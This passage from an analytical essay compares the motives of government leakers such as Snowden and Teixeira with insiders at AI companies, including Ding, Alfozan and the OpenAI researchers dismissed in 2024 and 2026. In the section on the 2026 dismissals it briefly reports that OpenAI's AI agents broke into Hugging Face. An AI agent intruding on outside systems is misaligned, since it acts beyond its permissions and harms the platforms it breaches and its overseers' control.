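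Snowden has said he wanted people to know how their government was watching them so that they could decide whether to allow it. He has said his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, denied to Congress that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans.

The House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, rejected this account. Its press release, *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), called Snowden a disgruntled employee who often clashed with his managers. The full report, *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), describes one of these clashes. In June 2012 Snowden installed a software update that crashed servers at several NSA sites, and a manager sent round a sarcastic email asking who was responsible. Snowden replied to everyone,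 added an executive several levels higher, and accused the manager of finger-pointing. He received a reprimand and apologised.

Snowden began downloading files in bulk on 12 July 2012, eight months before Clapper testified. The committee's summary says this was two weeks after the reprimand, but the dates in its footnotes make it nearly three. He also contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January 2013. Clapper's testimony therefore cannot be the reason he started, though it may have settled his last doubts about going public.

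The quarrel explains less than the dates suggest. Snowden had been falling out with managers since 2006, when he complained to the CIA's inspector general less than three months after joining the agency. The committee doesn't report that he took documents after any of those earlier disputes. His opinions weren't new either, since a colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. His job was new, however, as he had been in Hawaii for less than four months by July 2012. Opportunity may explain the timing just as well as resentment does.

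Some of Snowden's behaviour is hard to explain by ideology. According to the committee, he searched the network drives of people deciding whether to hire him for another NSA job, looking for files about hiring and promotion. He also allegedly found and used the answers to the employment test for that job. The NSA offered him a post at about $70,000 a year, but he thought he deserved nearly $120,000. He seems to have cared a lot about his status, but there is no evidence that he ever tried to sell a document.

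### Did Snowden raise concerns first?

In 2014 Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns about surveillance programmes to more than ten officials. The committee found no evidence for this. It found that he had visited a compliance officer in June 2012, upset about failing a course on surveillance law, and had emailed NSA lawyers in April 2013 to ask whether a training course was right to give executive orders the same legal rank as statutes. Neither was a complaint about what the NSA was doing, and he sent the email after he had removed documents.

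The committee's evidence is also limited because, to protect a possible trial, it interviewed neither Snowden nor his colleagues. It relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. It said none of them recalled him raising concerns about the legality or morality of surveillance, yet one colleague remembered him criticising it. Perhaps the committee did not count an opinion voiced to a workmate as raising a concern, in which case its disagreement with Snowden may partly be about what counts. But complaining informally to colleagues would still be less than what he told the European Parliament he had done.

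The best-known reply came from Barton Gellman, who had received documents from Snowden and reported on them for *The Washington Post*. In an article for The Century Foundation, he examined the committee's claims that Snowden was a habitual liar. The committee denied, for example, that Snowden had earned a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the state's record that he passed the test in 2004, and cited the diploma number. The committee also attributed Snowden's Army discharge to shin splints, while Gellman wrote that the diagnosis was stress fractures in both legs.

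These corrections make the committee seem less reliable and its other judgements about Snowden's character less convincing. But Gellman could respond only to the short public summary, because the rest of the review was still classified. He doesn't address the gap between July 2012 and Clapper's testimony, which is the committee's best argument about motive. He does challenge the committee's claim that Snowden could have safely used official whistleblower channels, and the full review partly supports him. In it, the committee concedes that the law it relies on most, a 1998 act on intelligence whistleblowers, does not explicitly forbid reprisals, but argues that Defense Department rules did.

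The committee says Snowden took 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence matters unrelated to anyone's privacy. Gellman objects that officials were counting everything Snowden could have reached or touched. The committee's review estimates that by August 2016 the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1% of the total, which would be fewer than 1,500 documents.

Snowden gave archives to four journalists, Greenwald, Poitras, Gellman and Ewen MacAskill, and left them to decide what to publish. He said in 2013 that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed, but the House Intelligence Committee doubts that he knows everything he removed. Both could be true if he took far more than he handed over, though the rest would still need to be accounted for. Snowden insists that he has not shared the full collection with anyone. The committee found, in its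 *Snowden report highlights*, that he has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he reached Moscow. Contact doesn't prove that he gave them documents, and Gellman points out that he was on his way to Ecuador when the United States revoked his passport and stranded him at the airport.

Nobody caught Snowden while he was copying files. A fellow administrator once asked why his network drive was so full, but accepted his explanation because it fitted his duties. He left for Hong Kong in May 2013 after telling his supervisor that he needed medical treatment. Booz Allen reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day Greenwald published the first story. Four days later, Snowden publicly identified himself as the source. American prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act, the main law against disclosing defence secrets.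 Russia gave him asylum and, in 2022, citizenship. He was still living in Moscow in October 2026. That month, his lawyer said that Snowden's wife and children were also applying for citizenship, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026).

Snowden was probably an ideological insider with a grievance. He held his views before he quarreled with his managers, ended his career by acting on them and chose recipients who could publish. The committee establishes that he began downloading documents eight months before the event he called his breaking point.

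### Teixeira

Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and maintained classified computers for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod, a job that did not require him to read what was on them. According to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, he ran hundreds of searches for classified documents that had nothing to do with his duties. From January 2022 he shared what he found on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers.

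Teixeira's account of his motive has changed. Before his sentencing in November 2024, his lawyers described him as autistic and isolated and, according to SecurityWeek, wrote that he wanted to educate his friends about world events. At a court martial in March 2025, CBS News reported, he said he had been exposing lies that President Biden had told the American people about the war in Ukraine. Two months later he told ABC that he had wanted to "educate the people" and would do it again. Fonseca (2025) notes in *Teixeira says he would leak military secrets again* that Teixeira's lawyer had just applied to President Trump for a pardon, and that Teixeira hoped the administration would see him as a supporter.

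By the time he applied for a pardon, Teixeira had an obvious reason to present himself as a political prisoner. He had claimed to be educating people before he applied, but he then said he was educating a group of friends, not the whole country.

The Justice Department alleged that Teixeira wanted to impress anonymous friends on the internet, and an FBI official added that he was boosting his ego. Fonseca quotes prosecutors as describing "an obsessive need to talk perhaps, not an obsessive need to tell the truth".

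Teixeira's choice of recipients is evidence against an ideological motive. He typed out intelligence reports, and later posted photographs of hundreds of documents, for a small circle of people he knew online. Someone trying to correct a national debate would probably have written to a journalist or posted the documents on a public site. The subjects included troop movements and the fighting in Ukraine. He apparently made no attempt to remove sensitive details, and nearly all of the documents still showed their classification markings. They reached the public because other users passed them on to larger groups. When they spread, he destroyed his devices, deleted his accounts and urged his online friends to delete theirs.

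Teixeira may well have held strong opinions about the war, and he could have wanted both to inform his friends and to impress them. But there is little sign from the time that he was trying to change anything. GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) reported that prosecutors had compared his case to those of Manning and Assange. The comparison made sense for the crime, but it doesn't explain his motive, which would fall under recognition or ingratiation in the categories of Herbig's study. He isn't much of a mercenary insider either, unless admiration counts as a personal advantage, which would be a very broad use of the term.

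In September 2022 a colleague at the base saw Teixeira take notes on classified intelligence, and a superior told him to stop. The next month he attended a briefing and asked questions so specific that his superiors ordered him to give up his "deep dives" into intelligence. Early in 2023 someone again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. Members of the unit dealt with all three incidents internally.

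The Air Force inspector general later found that some of Teixeira's colleagues knew about several incidents and deliberately did not report them in full because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if even one had come forward, the leak might have ended months earlier. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reports that the Air Force punished 15 people, some of whom lost command positions. But investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing anything (Stars and Stripes, 2023). They had seen someone who was too curious, which understandably looked like a fairly minor problem in an intelligence unit.

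The FBI identified Teixeira within days of the documents becoming widely known in April 2023. Investigators spoke to a member of his Discord group and obtained his account details from Discord, while reporters were also tracing him. He pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The judge told him at the sentencing that it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

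### Two believers who published nothing

Kendall Myers was teaching at the State Department's training institute when he visited Cuba in 1978. In a diary that the FBI later quoted, he wrote admiringly of Fidel Castro and bitterly about American politics. A Cuban official recruited him and his future wife, Gwendolyn, the following year. Kendall later became a senior analyst of European affairs in the department's intelligence bureau, with a top secret clearance, and passed information to Havana with Gwendolyn's help. They received medals and an evening with Castro in 1995, but Cuba paid only for their equipment and gave them no salary.

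The couple avoided exposure for thirty years. In April 2009, after Kendall had retired, an FBI agent posing as a Cuban intelligence officer approached him in Washington. Over several meetings the couple talked freely about their past and agreed to help again. Like Gregg Bergersen, they were fooled by a false flag, but this one appealed to their loyalty to a cause. They pleaded guilty, and in 2010 a judge sentenced Kendall to life without parole and Gwendolyn to 81 months. Kendall told the court that they had wanted to help the Cuban people defend their revolution.

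The Myerses were driven by ideology at least as clearly as Manning was. They acted on their beliefs for much longer, and the evidence of those beliefs dates from before the spying. Yet their leak resembled that of a paid agent such as Aldrich Ames, with one secret recipient and a steady supply of material over many years.

Manning and Snowden thought the public had a right to information it was missing, so only publication could achieve what they wanted. The Myerses thought a particular government deserved help, and publishing the material would have ended their usefulness to it. Predicting where an ideological insider will send material therefore also requires knowing whom the insider wants to help.

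### What carries over to a company

Staff at AI companies generally don't hold security clearances for their work, and most of what they know is not national defence information. An employee who gives an internal memo to a newspaper is more likely to face dismissal and a lawsuit than 15 years in prison. Manning and Snowden had to feel strongly enough to risk decades in prison. Someone with much milder beliefs might leak from a company, so company leakers need not resemble them in personality or commitment.

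An AI researcher who resigns in protest can usually say in public that the company is behaving recklessly, though a confidentiality agreement may restrict the details. Manning and Snowden lacked this option, because a person who objects to a secret government programme cannot legally describe it even after resigning. Some people who would leak if they worked in government may therefore quit an AI company and give interviews instead.

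The lack of clearances at AI companies probably matters less than it sounds. The government had vetted all three leakers, as well as Kendall Myers, and Snowden passed a polygraph in 2012 after an inconclusive first attempt. Their jobs seem more relevant, since Snowden and Teixeira maintained computer systems and could reach material they had no professional reason to read. AI companies also need administrators and support engineers with broad access, who may attract less attention than the researchers whose work they can see.

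Teixeira's case may be the most useful of the three for a company to think about, because an employee can have his motive without having a cause to serve or a buyer for the information. An employee who shares an unreleased result with friends in a private chat to seem important may not want to harm the company, but the friends can pass the result on to anyone.

These cases don't show how common each kind of leaker is. They became famous because the leaks were enormous and the leakers were publicly named. Someone who gives a reporter one document and is never identified may be far more typical.

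| | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira | Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Army intelligence analyst | NSA contractor, administrator then analyst | Air National Guard computer technician | State Department analyst and his wife |
| Stated motive | Start a debate about the wars and foreign policy | Inform the public about surveillance | Educate friends, later "the people" | Help Cuba defend its revolution |
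| Motive alleged by the state | Notoriety | Resentment at work | Ego and impressing friends | Commitment to Cuba |
| Material | About 700,000 documents | Up to 1.5 million documents taken, by a disputed count | Hundreds of documents | Intelligence passed over decades |
| Recipient | WikiLeaks, after trying newspapers | Four journalists | A small Discord group | Cuban intelligence |
| Selection before publication | Mostly by category | By journalists | None known | Never meant for publication |
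| How identified | A confidant reported her | Named himself | Online group and account records | FBI agent posing as a Cuban officer |
| Outcome | 35 years, commuted after about seven | Charged, living in Russia | 15 years | Life, and 81 months |

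## Who has taken secrets from AI companies for profit or for a foreign state?

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied designs for the company's AI supercomputers while starting a business in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. In two other cases, there are only accusations. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he took secrets to OpenAI, and prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recorder in a meeting room. Nobody accuses any of the three of selling documents for cash, as Aldrich Ames did.

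### Linwei Ding's two jobs

Ding moved from China to California at 23 and joined Google in 2019, after several years at chip design firms. He worked on data centres, including ways to link thousands of chips to train one model. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, reports that he began writing to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, without much success. One thought he had too little experience with graphics chips (GPUs), and another worried that Google's systems were so unusual that its engineers would struggle elsewhere.

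In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files of work notes to a personal account. In June Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and Ding accepted without leaving Google. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the engineer's uploads continued until about April 2023 and included more than two thousand pages of trade secrets. The Wire China's total of more than 14,000 pages covers everything he uploaded. The government said 2,425 of those pages, across 105 documents, contained trade secrets.

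The secrets described the equipment Google uses to train and run its largest models. They covered its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, as well as its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

Ding and Yuan planned to build a similar machine in China and tried to raise $5 million to $8 million, but investors turned them down. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that takes a 7% stake in the companies it backs. Prosecutors said he got in by passing off a video of Google's technology as his own work and inventing a reference from a Google vice president who had never met him.

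In November 2023, while Google still employed him, Ding pitched his own company on a stage in Beijing. One of his slides said that his team had developed Google's platform and would "replicate and upgrade it". The Chinese state owned some of the investors and customers he sought. He said that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan if the head of MiraclePlus also took part. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers.

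### How Google found out

Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some containing information about colleagues, and suspected that he was about to leave and poach people. An investigator questioned him by video while he was in China, and Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer.

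He gave notice on 26 December. Two or three days later, somebody outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour, searched its logs and found the rest of the uploads. It referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his house the next morning, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers told the jury that he had taken notes to remember his own work, and that many Silicon Valley engineers start a company before leaving their employer. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the trade secrets to anyone or opened them after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that anybody could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents.

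The jury deliberated for less than three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria did not consider him a flight risk and let him remain free until sentencing.

The most famous insider case at an AI company may therefore not have been much of a leak. Nobody proved that the stolen documents reached another person, and the charges did not require it. The closest thing to a disclosure was the video for MiraclePlus, which at least one of its executives watched.

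### What did Ding want?

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding had wanted more from his career. They said he stole to get rich, to make his company successful and to help organisations controlled by the Chinese government.

Ding seems to have been motivated more by the chance to run a company than by salary. Rongshu offered him about $168,000 a year, which was probably no more than he already earned at Google, including his shares. When one of his employees posted a photograph of the team on a train, he replied that such pictures would become historic, like those of Google or Apple.

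The timing of the first uploads also suggests that Ding was motivated by his career. He had been talking to a recruiter for nearly two years, and he began copying files the month he first spoke to Yuan. That August Yuan messaged him about Google's internal document library and asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. He had already copied hundreds of files by then, and he evidently understood the difference between those files and what he knew.

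The evidence that Ding was loyal to China is weaker than an espionage conviction might suggest. In late 2023 he applied for a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, which encourages skilled people to come and work in China. He wrote that he would help the country reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure, but applicants to such a programme have an obvious reason to say they want to help the government. He also cited China's national AI policies to investors, who would have wanted to know there was demand for his product.

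Ding's private messages are better evidence, because he had less to gain from sounding patriotic in them. A colleague compared their situation to that of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who left the United States in the 1950s and became a national hero in China. Ding laughed and asked to drop the subject. He may simply have been nervous, since in another exchange he told the colleague that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time.

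The verdict also doesn't settle whether he acted out of loyalty to China, because a founder who hopes to sell supercomputers to state-owned customers can intend to benefit the Chinese state for entirely commercial reasons. In March 2024, prosecutors charged him only with stealing trade secrets, and a Department of Justice official described him as trying to go into business with Chinese competitors. Prosecutors added the espionage counts almost a year later.

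The state does not seem to have pressured Ding. The Justice Department's account of the trial mentions no official who asked him for the files or threatened him.

In his first interview with the FBI, Ding said that he hadn't tried to sell anything and had taken the notes "only for my career". He meant this as a defence, but taking material to advance a career is a mercenary motive. The judge excluded the interview because the agents had not read Ding his rights, so the jury never heard the statement.

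"Mercenary" describes Ding fairly well if the word covers ambition as well as money. He resembles the "ambitious leader" in the CERT research. The thieves in that research often stole close to their resignation. Ding began copying 19 months before he gave notice, though he made his last download in his final weeks.

### What xAI says about Xuechen Li

xAI sued Li in a federal court in California in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarises the complaint. Li was one of the company's first engineers. According to xAI, he sold roughly $7 million of his shares in the company, suddenly quit three days later, and stole secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. When xAI confronted him, it says, he admitted in writing that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. A criminal lawyer was present.

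These are one side's accusations in a civil suit. xAI competes with OpenAI for engineers and customers, so it has a commercial interest in keeping Li's knowledge from OpenAI. If xAI describes the written admission accurately, it is strong evidence that Li took something, because a lawyer would normally advise a client against signing a false confession. It is weaker evidence of why he took it. The accusations against Li also don't show that OpenAI asked for the material or received any of it.

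If xAI is right, Li is the closest real counterpart to Dana when she takes her file to a competitor. His $7 million came from shares in the company he was leaving, not from selling secrets, and it suggests that he didn't urgently need a new salary. He might have wanted interesting work, a larger stake in a more successful company, or the use of methods he regarded as partly his own. These are all personal advantages, so the broad definition of a mercenary insider would cover him, but the word "mercenary" suggests a hunger for cash that xAI's own account doesn't really support. xAI doesn't allege that a foreign state was involved.

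### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the criminal complaint that followed. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Its contents were encrypted. Meetings there often covered unreleased research, product plans, business deals and the company's relations with governments.

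Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan put it there. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in the room. Security cameras had filmed him near it on several dates. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports two further allegations, that staff found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October and that Alfozan had a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia booked for 12 October. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

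Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. He faces one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and is not charged with espionage. His trial will begin on 20 January 2027, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026). The judge, Vince Chhabria, also presided over Ding's trial. At a hearing in November, he said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

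Prosecutors have since made broader claims than those in the complaint. They say that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, as Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports. At least one of the meetings allegedly included representatives of a foreign government, and many involved discussions that may contain trade secrets. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content. They add that he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. (The headline treats the recording as a fact, which no court has found.)

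OpenAI said in October that nobody had taken model weights, source code or customer data. Both statements could be true, because a recording of a meeting is none of those things.

### Was Alfozan working for Saudi Arabia?

Alfozan's motive is unproven, and so is the claim that he made the recordings at all.

Most of the prosecutors' evidence of Saudi ties concerns a job. They allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they have not named. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which retells a report by WIRED, says the royal was allegedly recruiting him to work on a forthcoming Saudi AI initiative. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. They also say he was in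 touch with the Saudi communications ministry.

After Alfozan's arrest, the Saudi consulate offered to help pay for his release. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets that his wife and infant son used to leave the country.

Alfozan's lawyers describe him as someone who wanted to stay in the United States. 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), a Chinese report on the October bail hearing, quotes one of them as saying that he was an immigrant with a green card, a few weeks away from citizenship. In November the defence said prosecutors had admitted that they had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's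 *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody on 19 October as a flight risk, troubled by what looked like a blank cheque from the consulate. On 24 November, Tse released him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked the next day for an order returning him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Alfozan's lawyer says his client has complied with all the conditions of his release.

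Prosecutors have used the Saudi ties mainly to argue that Alfozan might flee. A job offer, a family and a helpful government abroad may well make him a flight risk, but they don't show why he would have recorded his employer's meetings, or for whom. A consulate can also help a citizen after an arrest without having known anything about him beforehand.

Even if the jury convicts Alfozan, it will not have to decide on a motive. Someone could make such recordings to impress a future employer, to help a country, to sell them or to find out what executives were saying about their own staff. The royal's alleged message would appeal to both ambition and patriotism, so it wouldn't distinguish between the first two motives. Pressure is possible in principle, since a state that looks after a person's family can also threaten it, but prosecutors have described offers of help and no threats. It is too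 early to call Alfozan a mercenary or ideological insider, or to say that he leaked anything.

### What the cases have in common

As far as is publicly known, none of the three cases involves the theft of model weights. Ding would have needed a great deal of money and thousands of chips to use the designs he took. If Li took secrets about Grok, they could have helped a well-equipped rival much sooner. A state or an investor negotiating with OpenAI could have used recordings of the company's executives immediately.

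Ding took documents about the kind of systems he worked on, so he had an excuse to read them. Alfozan allegedly sought conversations that his job gave him no right to hear. If so, he would resemble Snowden or Teixeira more than Ding in that respect, whatever he wanted the material for.

| | Ding | Li | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Convicted on 14 counts | Civil suit by xAI | Pleaded not guilty, trial on 20 January 2027 |
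| Material | Chip and data centre designs, system software | Secrets about Grok (alleged) | Recorded meetings, photographed files (alleged) |
| Salary | 100,000 yuan a month from Rongshu, probably not the attraction | Not known | No payment reported |
| Job offer | Chief technology officer of Rongshu | OpenAI (alleged) | Saudi AI initiative (alleged) |
| Founding a company | Yes, Shanghai Zhisuan | Not reported | Not reported |
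| Loyalty to a state | Some evidence, mostly from applications and pitches | Not reported | Unproven |
| Pressure from a state | No evidence | Not reported | No evidence |
| Does "mercenary" fit? | Yes, if it includes ambition | Yes, if xAI is right | Unknown |

### Which thieves end up in court?

The three cases are too few to generalise from, and they aren't a fair sample. Laws on trade secrets and economic espionage fit an employee who leaves for a rival or has a foreign backer far better than one who gives a memo to a journalist or a safety group. The owner can also learn of a theft it would otherwise never have noticed from a rival's new product or a founder's pitch.

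Prosecutors put more effort into finding some kinds of thieves than others. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began during President Trump's first term, brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised the programme, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022 while promising to pursue Chinese economic espionage by other means. The Wire China describes Ding's case as exactly the kind the department wanted. Alfozan's eavesdropping charge carries a maximum sentence of five years, yet the directors of the FBI and national intelligence both commented on his arrest.

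The number of defendants with foreign ties is therefore weak evidence of how many of the people who take secrets from AI companies have such ties. An engineer who takes a few methods from one American company to another may never be noticed, and an employer who does notice may prefer a quiet settlement to a trial where its secrets would be evidence. Google's first inquiry into Ding ended when he signed a statement that he had deleted his files. The matter might well have ended there if he had joined another company in California instead of publicly presenting his plans in Beijing.

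## Who has disclosed AI companies' information out of conviction?

Most of the people who might qualify are safety researchers from OpenAI, and none is as clear an example as Chelsea Manning. OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information and three more in 2026 for allegedly mishandling it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was dismissed in 2024, and all three researchers dismissed in 2026 say they followed the company's normal practice. Others, such as Suchir Balaji and Jacob Coxon, left AI companies because of their beliefs and criticised the industry openly, apparently without giving anyone secret documents.

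### The document that Aschenbrenner shared

In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The site relied on one person with knowledge of the matter, and it was unclear what either man had leaked.

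Aschenbrenner gave his account two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he had spent a day writing a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then shared the document with three outside researchers for feedback. It still linked to some internal slides, but the link didn't work for anyone outside the company.

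Aschenbrenner and others pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part of his document. He says the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think this was sensitive, because OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year horizon a couple of months before he wrote the document. A research project's deadline is not quite the same as a company's private planning date for AGI, so a rival might have learned a little from the line, but probably not much.

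Aschenbrenner believes that OpenAI also fired him because of a memo he wrote in 2023. In it he argued that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and managers. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He says OpenAI told him when it fired him that it would only have warned him about the shared document if it had not already warned him about the memo.

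The memo was not a leak, because a company's directors are not outsiders. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the accusation of leaking concerned only the brainstorming document. OpenAI disputes his explanation. A spokesperson quoted in Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, said that the security concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its security and his departure. Transformer reported in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* that OpenAI did not respond when asked about the interview.

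Both sides could be partly right, because a company may punish a troublesome employee for a breach it would have overlooked in a popular one. The order of events in Aschenbrenner's account supports his suspicion. He says a lawyer first questioned him about his views on AGI, his loyalty to the company and his behaviour when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and that OpenAI found the document only afterwards, while searching his digital records. But companies also investigate people for good reasons, and he admits that he couldn't at first remember whom he had shared the document with, which OpenAI took as a lack of candour.

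### Was Aschenbrenner serving a cause?

Aschenbrenner's document was about safety, he sent it to researchers, and there is no sign that anyone paid him, so he looks more like an ideological insider than a mercenary one. By his own account, though, he differs from Manning, who knew that she was breaking the rules and did it because she thought the public needed the information. He says that colleagues shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time and that he was only asking for comments. If so, he was doing his job rather than breaking a rule for a cause, although his employer later called it a leak.

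His later career has made some people doubt his motives. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the arrival of AGI, and launched a hedge fund of the same name to bet on it. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Goldman reports that some former colleagues were struck by how quickly he did this and wondered whether he had been preparing it while still at OpenAI. A former OpenAI governance researcher told her that some people worried about AI risk "basically think he sold out".

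But he also told Patel that he had turned down OpenAI shares worth nearly $1 million because accepting them meant signing a confidentiality agreement. Both the fund and the shares are weak evidence of his motive for sharing the document, because he wrote it more than six months before his dismissal. Herbig advises giving more weight to evidence from the time of the act when studying spies, and the same applies here. The evidence from that time is an ordinary file that he shared openly from his work account.

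Two people also told Goldman that at a holiday party they heard Aschenbrenner tell Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, how many graphics chips OpenAI had. Both men deny it, and the allegation played no part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. If it happened, a belief about AI safety would hardly explain it. Telling an important guest an impressive number at a party is closer to Jack Teixeira's behaviour than to Manning's.

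Izmailov can't be classified from the original report, which mentions neither a document nor a recipient. His time on the safety team is not evidence that he leaked out of concern for safety.

### Three more dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's (2026) summary of the story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

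OpenAI's own statements were vaguer. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied the next morning that they had broken clear policies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said its investigation had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what they had disclosed, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. None of these statements identified a document, a recipient or a particular rule.

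The letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, is much more specific. It responds partly to rumours among OpenAI staff, so it answers some accusations that the company has never made in public.

**Contact with METR.** OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. Korbak was the technical contact. He says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the researchers add that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an inquiry while this one was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

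OpenAI has not confirmed that reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several violations of its information policies, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Even if Korbak is right about the reason, that doesn't settle whether he leaked, because an employee whose job is to talk to an outside body can still tell it more than his employer has approved. That depends on what he told METR, which neither side has disclosed.

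The case also shows how easily a company can change who counts as an insider. On 12 September, less than three weeks before news of the dismissals broke, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Sharing information that would be a leak to an evaluator with limited access might be an ordinary conversation with one who can see most of what staff see.

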